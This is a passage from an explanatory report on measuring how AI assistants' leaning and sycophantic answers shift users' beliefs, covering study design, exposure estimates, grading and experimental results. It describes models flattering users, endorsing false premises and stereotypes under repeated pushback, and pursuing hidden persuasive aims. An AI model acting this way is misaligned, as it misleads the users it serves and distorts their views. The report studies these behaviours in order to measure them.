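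*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) gives an example from a trial of a sleep apnoea treatment, where a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later scores would cut the number of patients per group from 170 to 62. That correlation may be optimistic, since *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* reports that most correlations between patients' earlier and later ratings of their own health fall between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, the number of patients falls by only 25%.

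Random error in either survey weakens the correlation between them, so the reliability of the questions limits how high that correlation can be. If people's real opinions correlate 0.9 between two surveys, a single question with 76% reliability will show a correlation of only 0.68, while the average of three such questions will show 0.81. Asking three questions each time instead of one would then cut the required number of people by nearly half. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) makes the general point that good design practices reinforce one another, and its recommendations include a survey before treatment and an index built from several questions.

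### When the average stays still and the camps move apart

Because sycophancy can leave the average unchanged, a study also needs measures that track each camp separately. In this invented table, four users rate a rent cap from 0 to 100, and the assistant shifts each rating by four points.

| | At the start | After a lean | After sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| User B | 38 | 42 | 34 |
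| User C | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| User D | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Mean shift | | +4 | 0 |
| Mean shift towards own starting side | | 0 | +4 |
| Spread (SD) | 28 | 28 | 32 |
| Share below 10 or above 90 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The remedy is to report all four measures in the lower rows. To get the *signed shift*, the evaluator subtracts each user's earlier rating from the later one and reverses the sign for users who started below the midpoint. A positive figure means people moved further towards the side they were already on. Users who started at the midpoint have no side, so they need a separate line.

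In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who had leaned towards a higher choice ended 0.113 SD lower than the no-chat group after chatting with the ordinary model, and those who had leaned towards a lower one ended 0.103 SD higher. If the two groups had been the same size, the average would have moved by 0.005 SD, which almost any study would report as no effect. The signed shift, which counts movement towards a person's initial leaning as positive, would have been about −0.11 SD.

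The spread and the share at the extremes are worth reporting because the signed shift is an average, so a few users moving far can produce the same figure as many moving slightly. The measures can also give conflicting results. Conlon and Schwardmann note that when most people start on one side, the gap between the camps can in principle widen while opinion across the whole population becomes less divided.

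*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* instead counts a shift as positive when it is toward the side the AI took. This is the right way to find out whether people followed the AI, but it depends on their having understood the AI's position. In 19.3% of cases, participants moved against that position. When the researchers used the position that participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%.

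### Regression to the mean and the ends of the scale

The signed shift is especially vulnerable to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. An extreme answer often partly reflects chance factors, such as a bad mood or a misread word, that seldom recur. If earlier and later answers correlate 0.8 and the spread stays the same, people who start 1 SD above the average will average only 0.8 SD above it next time, even if nothing has influenced them. In a population whose opinions form a bell curve centred on the midpoint, the signed shift would average −0.16 SD. If sycophancy pushed everyone 0.12 SD towards their own side, the average would still be −0.04 SD, and an evaluator with no comparison group would conclude that the assistant had made its users more moderate.

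A randomly assigned comparison group reveals the problem, because its members drift towards the middle as well. Subtracting earlier scores from later ones does not cure it. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, imagine a trial of acupuncture that has no effect, in which the treated patients happen to start with worse scores. Their later scores make acupuncture look harmful, while their changes make it look helpful. The correct approach is to fit the equation

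later score = *a* + *b* × earlier score + *c* × group

where *c* is the effect of the treatment. For sycophancy the equation needs a further term that lets the effect differ between the two camps, because otherwise *c* averages over both and comes out near zero. With camps of similar size, detecting a signed shift takes about as many people as detecting a mean shift of the same size. It also helps to survey people twice before the study begins, using one survey to decide which side they are on and the other as the starting point.

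The ends of the scale can also hide drift. A user who starts at 98 can barely move up, however much the assistant flatters her. Near the end of a scale, random noise can push answers only inwards, which looks like moderation. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this and found that typical answers in most of their tasks were far from the limits. If many users start near an end, a more demanding statement ("The city should cap rents even if fewer homes get built") gives them room to move.

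### Surveys that change the answers

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because people who have just discussed rents with an AI are more likely to guess the purpose than people who discussed recipes. The signs of this error are a shift in answers to the obvious question but not to related ones, and a larger shift among participants who correctly guess the purpose when asked at the end.

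*The AI's Poker Face* hid its question about feminism among others on social media and climate change. It used one question instead of several so that people would not anchor on their first answers. This conflicts with the advice to average several questions, but asking them well before or after the treatment can help. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* recommends collecting background measures some time before the treatment, when people are less likely to connect the two. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) presented its follow-up, at least four weeks later, as an unrelated study. A lasting effect is also some evidence that people were not just trying to please the researchers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) could still detect AI's effect on attitudes five to ten months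 later, which they consider hard to explain by a wish to please them.

Repeated questions can also change opinions directly. Someone who rates a rent cap every week may start reading about it, or may settle on a number and repeat it, which would hide real drift. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, defends asking the same question before and after treatment in survey experiments, but a dozen weekly surveys repeat the question many more times. The surveys might also prompt participants to ask the assistant about rents, which would add to the nudges under study. To check for these effects, researchers can survey a randomly chosen group only at the end and compare their answers with everyone else's.

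### Dropout, news and changing scales

Dropout can produce drift even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 50 users rate the cap at 30 and another 50 rate it at 70. If ten of the users who rated it at 30 find the leaning answers irritating and quit, the average rises from 50 to 52.2, or by 0.09 SD. Such losses are common. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), for example, women and Republicans were more likely than others to leave after the first session. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing who left each group if the study is large enough. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a two-week study of moral judgements with 47 people at follow-up, is probably too small.

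Adjusting for earlier answers corrects the error in the rent-cap example, but it doesn't help if people leave because their views are changing. In that case, researchers can calculate *Lee bounds*. They remove people from the group with the higher return rate until the rates match, starting with those who gave the highest answers. They then repeat the calculation, starting with those who gave the lowest. The true effect should lie between the two results if the treatment affects people's willingness to return in only one direction. Dropout differed between conditions in two of the four studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but AI's advantage over human persuaders remained positive at both bounds. Small drifts are more sensitive to differences in dropout. If 97% of one group and 95% of the other return, the bounds lie about 0.05 SD either side of the estimate, which is nearly half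 of the running example's drift.

News is easier to deal with. The rise in rents that shifted beliefs across the whole city by 0.10 SD would affect both groups at about the same time, so surveying them on the same days cancels out its effect. The exception is news that users hear from the assistant, because how the assistant reports a rise in rents is part of the influence under study.

A harder problem is that users may start to read the scale differently. Someone who considered a 5% limit on annual rent increases strong support for rent control may learn from the assistant that some cities have frozen rents completely. She still wants the 5% limit, but now rates her support at 60 instead of 75. A comparison group doesn't correct this, since only the assistant's users learned about the freezes. The evaluator can detect it by also asking the user for the highest annual increase she would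 allow, or by having her rate the views of an invented person who wants a 5% limit. If her rating of that person falls along with her own, she is probably reading the scale differently rather than changing her opinion.

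## Measuring how much nudging users receive

In the running example so far, every user gets two answers a week that lean towards a rent cap. Real use is much less even. Many people never ask about rents, some ask once after a letter from the landlord, and someone who works for a tenants' union may ask several times a day. An evaluator therefore needs to know how exposure is distributed among users as well as its average.

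### Four factors and an uneven distribution

Average exposure is the product of four quantities:

average exposure = share of users who raise the question × answers each of them gets per week × share of those answers that tilt × average strength of the tilt

Strength is relative to a standard nudge, here one that moves a reader 0.01 SD, so an answer that tilts half as much counts as 0.5. Suppose 40% of users raise the subject of rents and get 6.25 answers a week on average, of which 80% lean at standard strength. Average exposure is then 0.4 × 6.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 2 nudges a week, as before. Among 1,000 users, those nudges might fall like this:

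| Users | Leaning answers a week, each | Share of all leaning answers | Drift once it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 250 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.06 SD |
| 100 | 5 | 25% | 0.30 SD |
| 50 | 25 | 62.5% | 1.5 SD |

The average drift is still 0.12 SD, but most users' beliefs have not moved at all, and 5% of users receive almost two-thirds of the nudges. The 1.5 SD figure is probably far too high, because the twenty-fifth answer in a week is likely to shift beliefs less than the first. Even so, anyone looking for harm should check those 50 users before the other 950.

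Uneven exposure also makes the average hard to estimate. A random sample of 100 users could easily give any figure from 0.9 to 3.1 nudges a week, depending mostly on how many heavy users it included. Getting within 10% of the true average would take about 2,900 users.

One week of data also can't show whether the same 50 people are heavy users every week. If users took turns being heavy users, each would average two nudges a week over the year, and nobody would drift by 1.5 SD. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking the same people for months.

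Two nudges a week on one political question is a lot for an average user. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations, using a broad definition that includes asking for help with a government form. If the same share of messages is political, someone who sends three or four messages a day sends about one political message a week, across all political subjects. The running example fits a keen user, or a city where the cap is the main news.

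### Real logs, donated chats and simulated users

The most direct way to estimate exposure is to label a sample of real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million Claude conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier found that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Filtering by user keeps frequent users from dominating the sample, but it discards information about how often each person returns.

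Other sampling rules hide heavy use in similar ways. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled at most 20 conversations per user and dropped anyone with fewer than five. Such a cap is reasonable for studying what people ask about, but in the running example, counting at most five leaning answers per person per week would halve the measured average.

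Outside researchers mostly rely on public collections of conversations, and their results depend on how those conversations were collected. Zu found political content in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their data, but in 18.7% of conversations that people chose to publish through share links. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses. To remove likely shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped 3,099 addresses that held 677,000 conversations, an average of about 218 each. A university library and one person who talks to a chatbot all day can look alike in such data, so the filter may remove the heavy users who matter most for measuring accumulated influence.

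People can also donate their chat histories. A donated history can show what one person asked over months, and researchers can survey the donor as well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes a large donation project in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, after earlier ones in Europe and the United States. However, donors are volunteers and may withhold embarrassing chats. Their chatbot histories also leave out the AI summaries they read in search engines and messaging apps.

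Some collections of donated chat logs deliberately cover extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. This suggests how strong exposure can become for a few people, but doesn't show how many such people there are.

Simulation avoids privacy problems. A second model plays a user with a set opinion and talks to the assistant for as many turns or sessions as the evaluator wants. The evaluator can then repeat the conversation with a user who holds the opposite opinion, which real logs seldom allow. But simulation can't show how many people raise a question or how often, and simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

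In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accepted or amplified a user's argument, first with messages from real debates on Debate.org and then with simulated users. By the fifth turn, models did so for 39.0% of left-leaning users in the real debates and 81.9% of the simulated ones. The researchers attribute the gap to simulated users pressing one point, while real debaters had been addressing each other and often moved on. The ranking of different kinds of user was almost the same in both settings (*r* = 0.94), so simulation may be better for comparing conditions than for estimating how much agreement real users get.

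### Scoring the tilt of an answer

Scoring a tilt requires a written rubric and a definition of neutral. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The researchers checked the grader with their own reference answers, and even those scored above zero.

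This score doesn't show the direction of a nudge, so it is less useful for studying how nudges accumulate. An assistant that favours tenants in one answer and landlords in the next could score the same as one that always favours tenants, although only the second would push its users steadily one way. The score also mixes lean with sycophancy, because one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's view both add to the same total.

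A signed scale from −1 (against the cap) to +1 (for it) solves both problems if the evaluator asks each question twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the answers score *s*₁ and *s*₂ respectively, then

lean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2 and sycophancy = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

An assistant that scores +0.5 with the supporter and −0.1 with the opponent has a lean of 0.2 and a sycophancy of 0.3.

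Because a model usually does the grading, people need to check a sample. In *SPINE*, a test of whether models abandon correct positions under pressure, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a person label 100 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person and the grader agreed on 88%. The grader had judged that the model gave in on half of these replies, so guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved: (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. Elbouanani and colleagues combined the verdicts of several grading models by majority vote and excluded any model from grading its own answers.

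High agreement on a balanced sample can still produce a bad estimate when tilted answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers lean, and the grader catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 neutral ones. It flags 288 answers in all, nearly three times the true number. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

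Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1%. Estimating the error rates requires people to check both the answers the grader flagged and those it passed.

### What audits of lean and sycophancy have found

When OpenAI applied its grading method to real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. At the 18 billion messages a week that Zu cites for July 2025, that is at most 1.8 million responses a week, or one for every 390 users. The assistant in the running example leans almost 800 times as often. The true rate could be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because a grader looking for signs of bias in single answers may miss one that only lists the benefits to tenants before the costs to builders. OpenAI also left out behaviour tied to web search, where the choice of sources can tilt an answer.

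Elbouanani and colleagues found a much stronger political lean in four older models with downloadable weights. They simulated nearly 150,000 conversations, including a version that separated the user's politics from the position the user defended. In that version, the models adopted 40.3% of arguments for progressive positions on the first turn and 68.4% by the fifth. For conservative positions, adoption rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. The rise on both sides looks like sycophancy, and the gap between the sides looks like a lean. When the researchers trained two of the models further on articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, left-leaning users largely lost their advantage over right-leaning users. An audit of a model's lean may therefore become inaccurate after the next update.

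Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, or about one in 185 of all the conversations sampled. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships, which made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. An automated grader produced these figures, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand. Under a broader definition, the rate is much higher. Conlon and Schwardmann found that every model they tested offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

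Users who push back get more sycophancy. Anthropic's rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Tang and colleagues took this much further, with a simulated user who never gives in and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply. They used 100 questions that rested on a false premise and 100 that rested on a stereotype. This table gives the share on which each model ended up endorsing the premise:

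| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include a few questions (2% to 8%) on which the model lacked the correct answer from the start, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the grader. Even so, a five-turn test would have shown GPT-5.6 Terra never giving in on stereotypes. SYCON Bench, an earlier test, stops after five turns and, according to *FIGS* (2026), also misses accommodation that builds up gradually without the model changing sides.

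How often people press a model this hard matters as much as how often it gives in. If one conversation in a thousand contained 25 turns of determined disagreement, and the model gave in during 97% of those conversations, fewer than 0.1% of all conversations would be affected. The few people who argue this way would still get a lot of false agreement.

Gentler or cruder pressure produces different rates. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that repeated false statements 50 times each to seven older models. The models affirmed them in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of 100 false statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition.

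Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show why such rates are hard to compare. In about 760,000 short tests, they gave models their own earlier answer followed by one line from a user, and compared the result with the same test without that line. On moral questions, a line stating the opposite opinion raised the share of answers GPT-5 mini reversed by 38.1 percentage points, while a line mildly disputing its answer raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

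Models also yielded far more often on questions where their own answers had varied between attempts. Huang and Zhang therefore recommend reporting the effect for each kind of question, along with how common that kind is. An evaluator of rent-cap answers could similarly measure sycophancy separately for users who state an opinion, users who object and users who only ask, then weight each rate by how common that kind of user is in real logs.

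### Models whose positions change during a conversation

A model's lean, measured in a fresh chat, may change as the conversation grows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that added text to the conversation, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%.

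Tasks with no persuasive aim had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. After researching a topic on the web, no model changed more than 10.8%, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7%. GPT-5's choices in practical tasks that implied a political position shifted more, by 9.9%, so a model's stated opinions may understate how much its work for users has changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. In one part of Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without pressure from the user.

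In the rent-cap study, a tenant who has pasted in a union's leaflets may therefore get answers that lean differently from those in the evaluator's empty test chats, so test conversations should include documents and remembered history like those real users bring.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2025) measured how much users and chatbots each changed their positions. Each of the 266 participants got one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to start on the opposite side, and the rest read a fixed opposing statement. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points with a standard chatbot and 0.93 with one that had personal details about them, compared with 0.75 for those who only read the statement. The standard chatbot's position changed by 1.19 points and the personalised one's by 1.48,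 mostly towards the user. In 44 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 22 mainly because the person did.

The study is too small to show that people were unaffected. The 0.12-point difference between the standard chatbot and the statement has a margin of error of roughly 0.34 points, and the measure counts movement in any direction, so it includes random variation between a person's two answers. The paper gives its final sample as 259, but its three groups add up to 249. The change in the chatbots is clearer, though they may have been partly returning to what the model would have said without instructions. An evaluator who scored only the opening message would have overestimated how much opposition these users met.

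### BeliefShift and the beliefs of scripted users

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, extended simulation to many sessions. They assembled 2,400 invented histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which a user's views on health, politics, personal values or products develop over time. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others the user contradicts an earlier view or comes under conversational pressure without new evidence. Annotators rated the user's position after each session on several scales from −1 to 1. Seven models then estimated those positions from the transcripts, and four metrics compared the estimates with the ratings:

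- *Belief Revision Accuracy* applies after new evidence. It is 1 minus the model's error divided by the size of the user's change. If the user moves from 0.6 to 0.2 and the model estimates 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.
- *Drift Coherence Score* applies to sessions without new evidence. It is 1 minus the similarity in direction between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's rated position.
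- *Contradiction Resolution Rate* is the average mark human judges give for acknowledging a contradiction and trying to reconcile it.
- *Evidence Sensitivity Index* is how often the model's estimate moves by more than 0.15 after new evidence, minus how often it does so without any.

With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o did best on revision accuracy (0.83) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on drift coherence (0.81) and evidence sensitivity (+0.63), though both models are now old.

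BeliefShift's drift score has a mathematical flaw. If the user's position doesn't change, the similarity term is zero, and the model gets a perfect score however far its own estimate moves. The paper's claim that models nudge users away from their earlier beliefs is also unsupported, because the users are characters in finished scripts and a model can't change what they think. BeliefShift measures how well a model keeps track of someone's views. That skill could help an assistant flatter a user or notice that the user is drifting, and the scores don't distinguish between these uses.

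### Benchmark scores and changes in people

Tests of sycophancy and lean can help estimate users' exposure by measuring how often and how strongly answers tilt. How far users' beliefs drift also depends on the users themselves, who may skip the tilted sentence, know the argument already or distrust the assistant. Anthropic likewise notes that the transcripts in its own study cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

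Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether scores for manipulation or persuasion correlate with changes in belief. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as encouraging them to spend more. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, which produced nine scores. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (*ρ* = 0.137, or about 2% of the variation in rank).

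Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. But the models had also seen the person's first rating, so some of that correlation may come from regression to the mean rather than from the conversation.

The scores may still be useful despite the weak correlations. Changes in participants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose a score perfectly identified the half of conversations that moved people by three points, and the other half had no effect on average. Its correlation with the change in ratings would still be only about 0.07, because three points is small compared with the variation from everything else that shifts a person's answer. A benchmark could therefore detect real nudges and still fail to predict how any one user's beliefs will change.

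## Measuring how far a single nudge moves people

Scores for tilt and persuasiveness predict changes in belief poorly, so an evaluator has to measure *potency* in people. The running example assumes that one leaning answer about rents moves an average user 0.01 SD. Most of the experiments described here found effects at least ten times as large, partly because the researchers made their systems lean much more strongly than an ordinary assistant would.

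### Comparing a tilted answer with an even-handed one

In the basic experiment, researchers ask people for their view, randomly give them either a tilted or an even-handed version of the same help, and then ask for their view again. The potency of the tilt is the difference between the two groups' average changes, divided by the standard deviation.

The choice of baseline matters as much when measuring the effect of one AI answer as when measuring a year's drift in beliefs. Suppose people first rate a rent cap at 50 on average. They later rate it at 51.5 if they read a tilted summary of the proposal, 51.25 if they read an even-handed one, and 51 if they read none. The tilt added 0.25 points, or 0.01 SD. Comparing ratings after the tilted summary with ratings after no summary would give 0.5 points, and comparing them with people's earlier ratings would give 1.5.

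The even-handed version is hard to write because it has to match the tilted one in length, detail and tone. Researchers can do without it by writing two versions that tilt in opposite directions and halving the difference between their effects, though this works only if the two tilts are equally strong.

### Writing assistants that lean

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

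*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. Another group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. The rest read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. The autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than the control group (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

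*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people who adapt an AI's text to their own tone and experience build its framing into their own reasoning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might also infer their opinion from what they had just written, or adjust their survey answers to match it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The last would be the least worrying, since people who want to look consistent with an essay they finished minutes earlier may not have changed their minds.

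About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. But if seeing a suggestion is enough to shift attitudes, a log of only accepted suggestions will undercount exposure.

For the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with GPT-4 suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift, although an experiment this size could have missed a modest reduction.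 Most participants considered the AI reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

The half-point effect came from a whole writing session in which every suggestion could lean the same way. If a session contained 20 suggestions and each contributed equally, one suggestion would move people about 0.02 SD, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects add up this way. They also compared these sessions with unaided writing, not with even-handed autocomplete.

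Suggestions can change decisions as well as opinions. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* describes an experiment in which evaluators offered a job candidate named Jennifer significantly less than one named John when the suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions emphasised analytical skill and confidence. Neutral suggestions left an existing bias in place in this experiment, so a comparison group that receives them may still be biased.

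### Search summaries and the wording of an answer

An AI summary at the top of a search page is closer to a single nudge than a whole writing session is. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. The pages had a summary stressing benefits, a summary stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries moved attitudes 0.25 SD in the favourable direction and the harm summaries 0.27 SD in the unfavourable direction. Halving the distance between the two groups gives a potency of 0.26 SD. The two effects are opposite and nearly equal, so the presence of a summary seems to have mattered little apart from its slant.

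The effects differed for other outcomes. The harm summaries reduced support for related policies by 0.23 SD, while the benefit summaries raised it by only 0.04 SD, which was not significant. Position also mattered, at least for the harm summaries, which moved attitudes 0.17 SD further at the top of the page than in the middle.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* comes closer to comparing two versions of the same answer. Each participant rated 24 claims before and after seeing an AI response, and the researchers varied the responses' detail and tone separately. A response with little detail had one source and one fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each and several statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

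Extra detail moved people 3.7 points further towards the AI's side on the 0–100 scale. Compared with a hedged tone, a plain tone moved them 5.8 points further and an emphatic tone 3.4 points further. The emphatic tone was no better than the hedged one at getting people to change sides. An assistant could therefore tilt its answers about the rent cap by citing two studies for the cap and hedging the case against it, even if it said nothing false and gave both sides equal space.

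These differences between versions are more reliable than the study's total shifts, which averaged 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions, because no group rated the claims twice without reading a response. The AI was also always right about the facts, so people who moved towards it on those claims were learning something. Participants could see their earlier rating on the slider, which may have made them more aware of changing it. Unlike the people who used biased autocomplete, they reported being influenced, rating the AI's influence at 67 out of 100 on facts and 55 on opinions.

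### Sycophancy in a single conversation

To measure how much sycophancy moves people, researchers have to vary whether the AI takes the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or one instructed to do the opposite. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) than those who talked to the other version. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75).

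In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single AI verdict. The effect on how right they felt was twice as large, at 2.07 points. People probably had weak opinions about a quarrel they had just read about, so they may have adopted the AI's view more readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people. They again found that one interaction made people less willing to make amends.

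The sycophantic GPT-4o endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but the version it was compared with is unrealistic, since few assistants are designed to tell users that they behaved badly. Sycophancy accounts for about half of the 1.03-point difference if the two versions moved users equally far in opposite directions, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

Conlon and Schwardmann make the same criticism. In their experiment, the more sycophantic model favoured arguments for the user's leaning about twice as strongly as the ordinary one, yet it did not push the camps significantly further apart than no chat did (*p* = 0.34). The two studies differ in subject and outcome as well as comparison group, so sycophancy may really have a stronger effect in personal quarrels than in decisions about money.

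Several parts of a sycophantic answer could also affect users. Rathje and colleagues attribute the rise in extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, and people's greater enjoyment to validation. If an assistant stopped complimenting users but kept selecting facts the same way, they might therefore enjoy it less but still become just as extreme and certain in their views.

### Why overt persuasion is a poor substitute

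The largest experiments on AI and belief concern overt persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group, while a 200-word message it wrote moved them 6.1 points.

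Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the most persuasive setup in one study could move opinions by an estimated 16 points. They also describe an experiment in which over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by only 2 or 3 points.

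One problem with scaling down one of these figures to estimate the effect of a single nudge is that overt persuaders work by supplying a lot of information. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, an instruction to present facts and evidence was the most effective. By contrast, an assistant drafting a letter to a landlord may contribute only one slanted sentence, and the user is thinking about the letter.

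People may also resist an argument or examine it more closely when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them, whereas they may not scrutinise a slanted summary in this way. Estimating a nudge's effect by scaling down the effect of open persuasion could therefore give a figure that is too high, because nudges get less attention, or too low, because they meet less resistance. A model's skill at arguing on request is also not good evidence of how often it slants its answers when nobody has asked it to argue.

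### The results on one scale

The conversions to SD units below assume an SD of 25 points for 0–100 scales and 1.2 points for the five-point scale. For the sycophancy experiment, the SD can be estimated from the width of the confidence interval. With 400 people in each group, the margin of 0.225 points should equal 1.96 × SD × √(2/400), which gives an SD of about 1.6.

| Nudge | Comparison | Effect in SD | 95% interval |
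|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary stressing benefits (Xu and colleagues) | No summary | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Search summary stressing harms | No summary | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| More detail in an answer (*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*) | Less detail | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Plain tone in an answer | Hedged tone | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Biased autocomplete for one essay (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Writing unaided | about 0.4 | roughly 0.3 to 0.5 |
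| Sycophantic chat, effect on feeling in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | Critical chat | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Overt persuasion by GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | No persuasive conversation | 0.36 | – |

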